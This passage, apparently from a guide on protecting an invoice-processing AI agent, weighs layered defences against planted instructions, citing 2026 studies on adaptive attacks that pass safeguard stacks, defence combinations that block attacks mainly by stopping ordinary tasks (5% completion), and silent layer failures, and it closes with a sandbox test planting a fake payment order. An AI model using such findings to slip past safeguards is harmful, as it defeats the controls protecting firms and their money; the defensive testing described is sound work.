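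*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested adaptive attacks on safeguards against harmful requests to a chat model, not an agent with tools. Attacks got through a stack of six safeguards 57% of the time, compared with 47% predicted from tests of each safeguard alone. The best single safeguard let 65% through, so the other five added little protection. The main test used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current systems. The method still applies, because only an attack on the whole stack shows how its layers affect one another.

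### Whether more layers are worth the complexity and cost

Critics of defence in depth can point to combinations of defences that block attacks mainly by keeping agents from doing their work. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences, in 66 configurations, against planted instructions. Most runs used AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
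|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Marks around untrusted text, and fewer available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Marks on untrusted text, two filters on tool results, and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The four-defence stack had the best results when judged only by successful attacks, but it completed just 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of its 38 failures to interactions between defences. In the stacks they examined, one defence might rewrite words that a later check needed, delete evidence that justified a tool call, or add marks that corrupted a file's identifier. Against attacks designed for each stack, the two-defence and four-defence versions both failed 8.0% of the time, so the more complex stack had no measured advantage on that test.

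Repairing the connections between the four defences raised task completion to 35.0%, still less than half the rate with no defences. On six other stacks of defences, an automated repair method raised completion from 85.4% to 100%. Problems caused by interactions between defences can therefore often be fixed, but someone has to test for them.

A broken layer may not be obvious. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for agents' stored memories and found that, when the defences were combined, one could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but they point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

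Some layers take far more time than others. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, checking tool calls and filtering tool results increased the average task time from about 15 seconds to nearly 16 minutes. The two-defence stack took about 23 seconds and used 40% fewer tokens than the unprotected agent. Sandlock's 5 milliseconds would make no practical difference to an invoice agent. For the overnight hold, reviewing 20 orders a day at one minute each takes nearly seven hours of staff time a month, and approval fatigue may make the reviews less careful.

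The false confidence that layers can create is harder to measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a model trained to recognise harmful requests let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another. Layers may also concentrate on familiar threats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorted defences by the part of the system they protect and how long an attack takes to develop. Seven of the 28 combinations had no defence. Adding another text filter would not close such gaps.

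The objection applies most to stacks of models and filters that read or rewrite the same text. It applies less to a daily limit at the bank, which doesn't change what the agent reads and still works if every filter fails. For the invoice agent, a few simple controls in different places are likely to give more protection than a long chain of similar checks.

The firm can test this on a copy of its system that can't move real money. It should first run ordinary invoices to confirm the agent can still do its job. Then it can switch off the purchase-record check, submit an invoice with a planted payment order, and see whether the test bank refuses the payment and whether the alert reaches Weber. Repeating the test with a different layer switched off each time would show which failures the remaining layers can handle.
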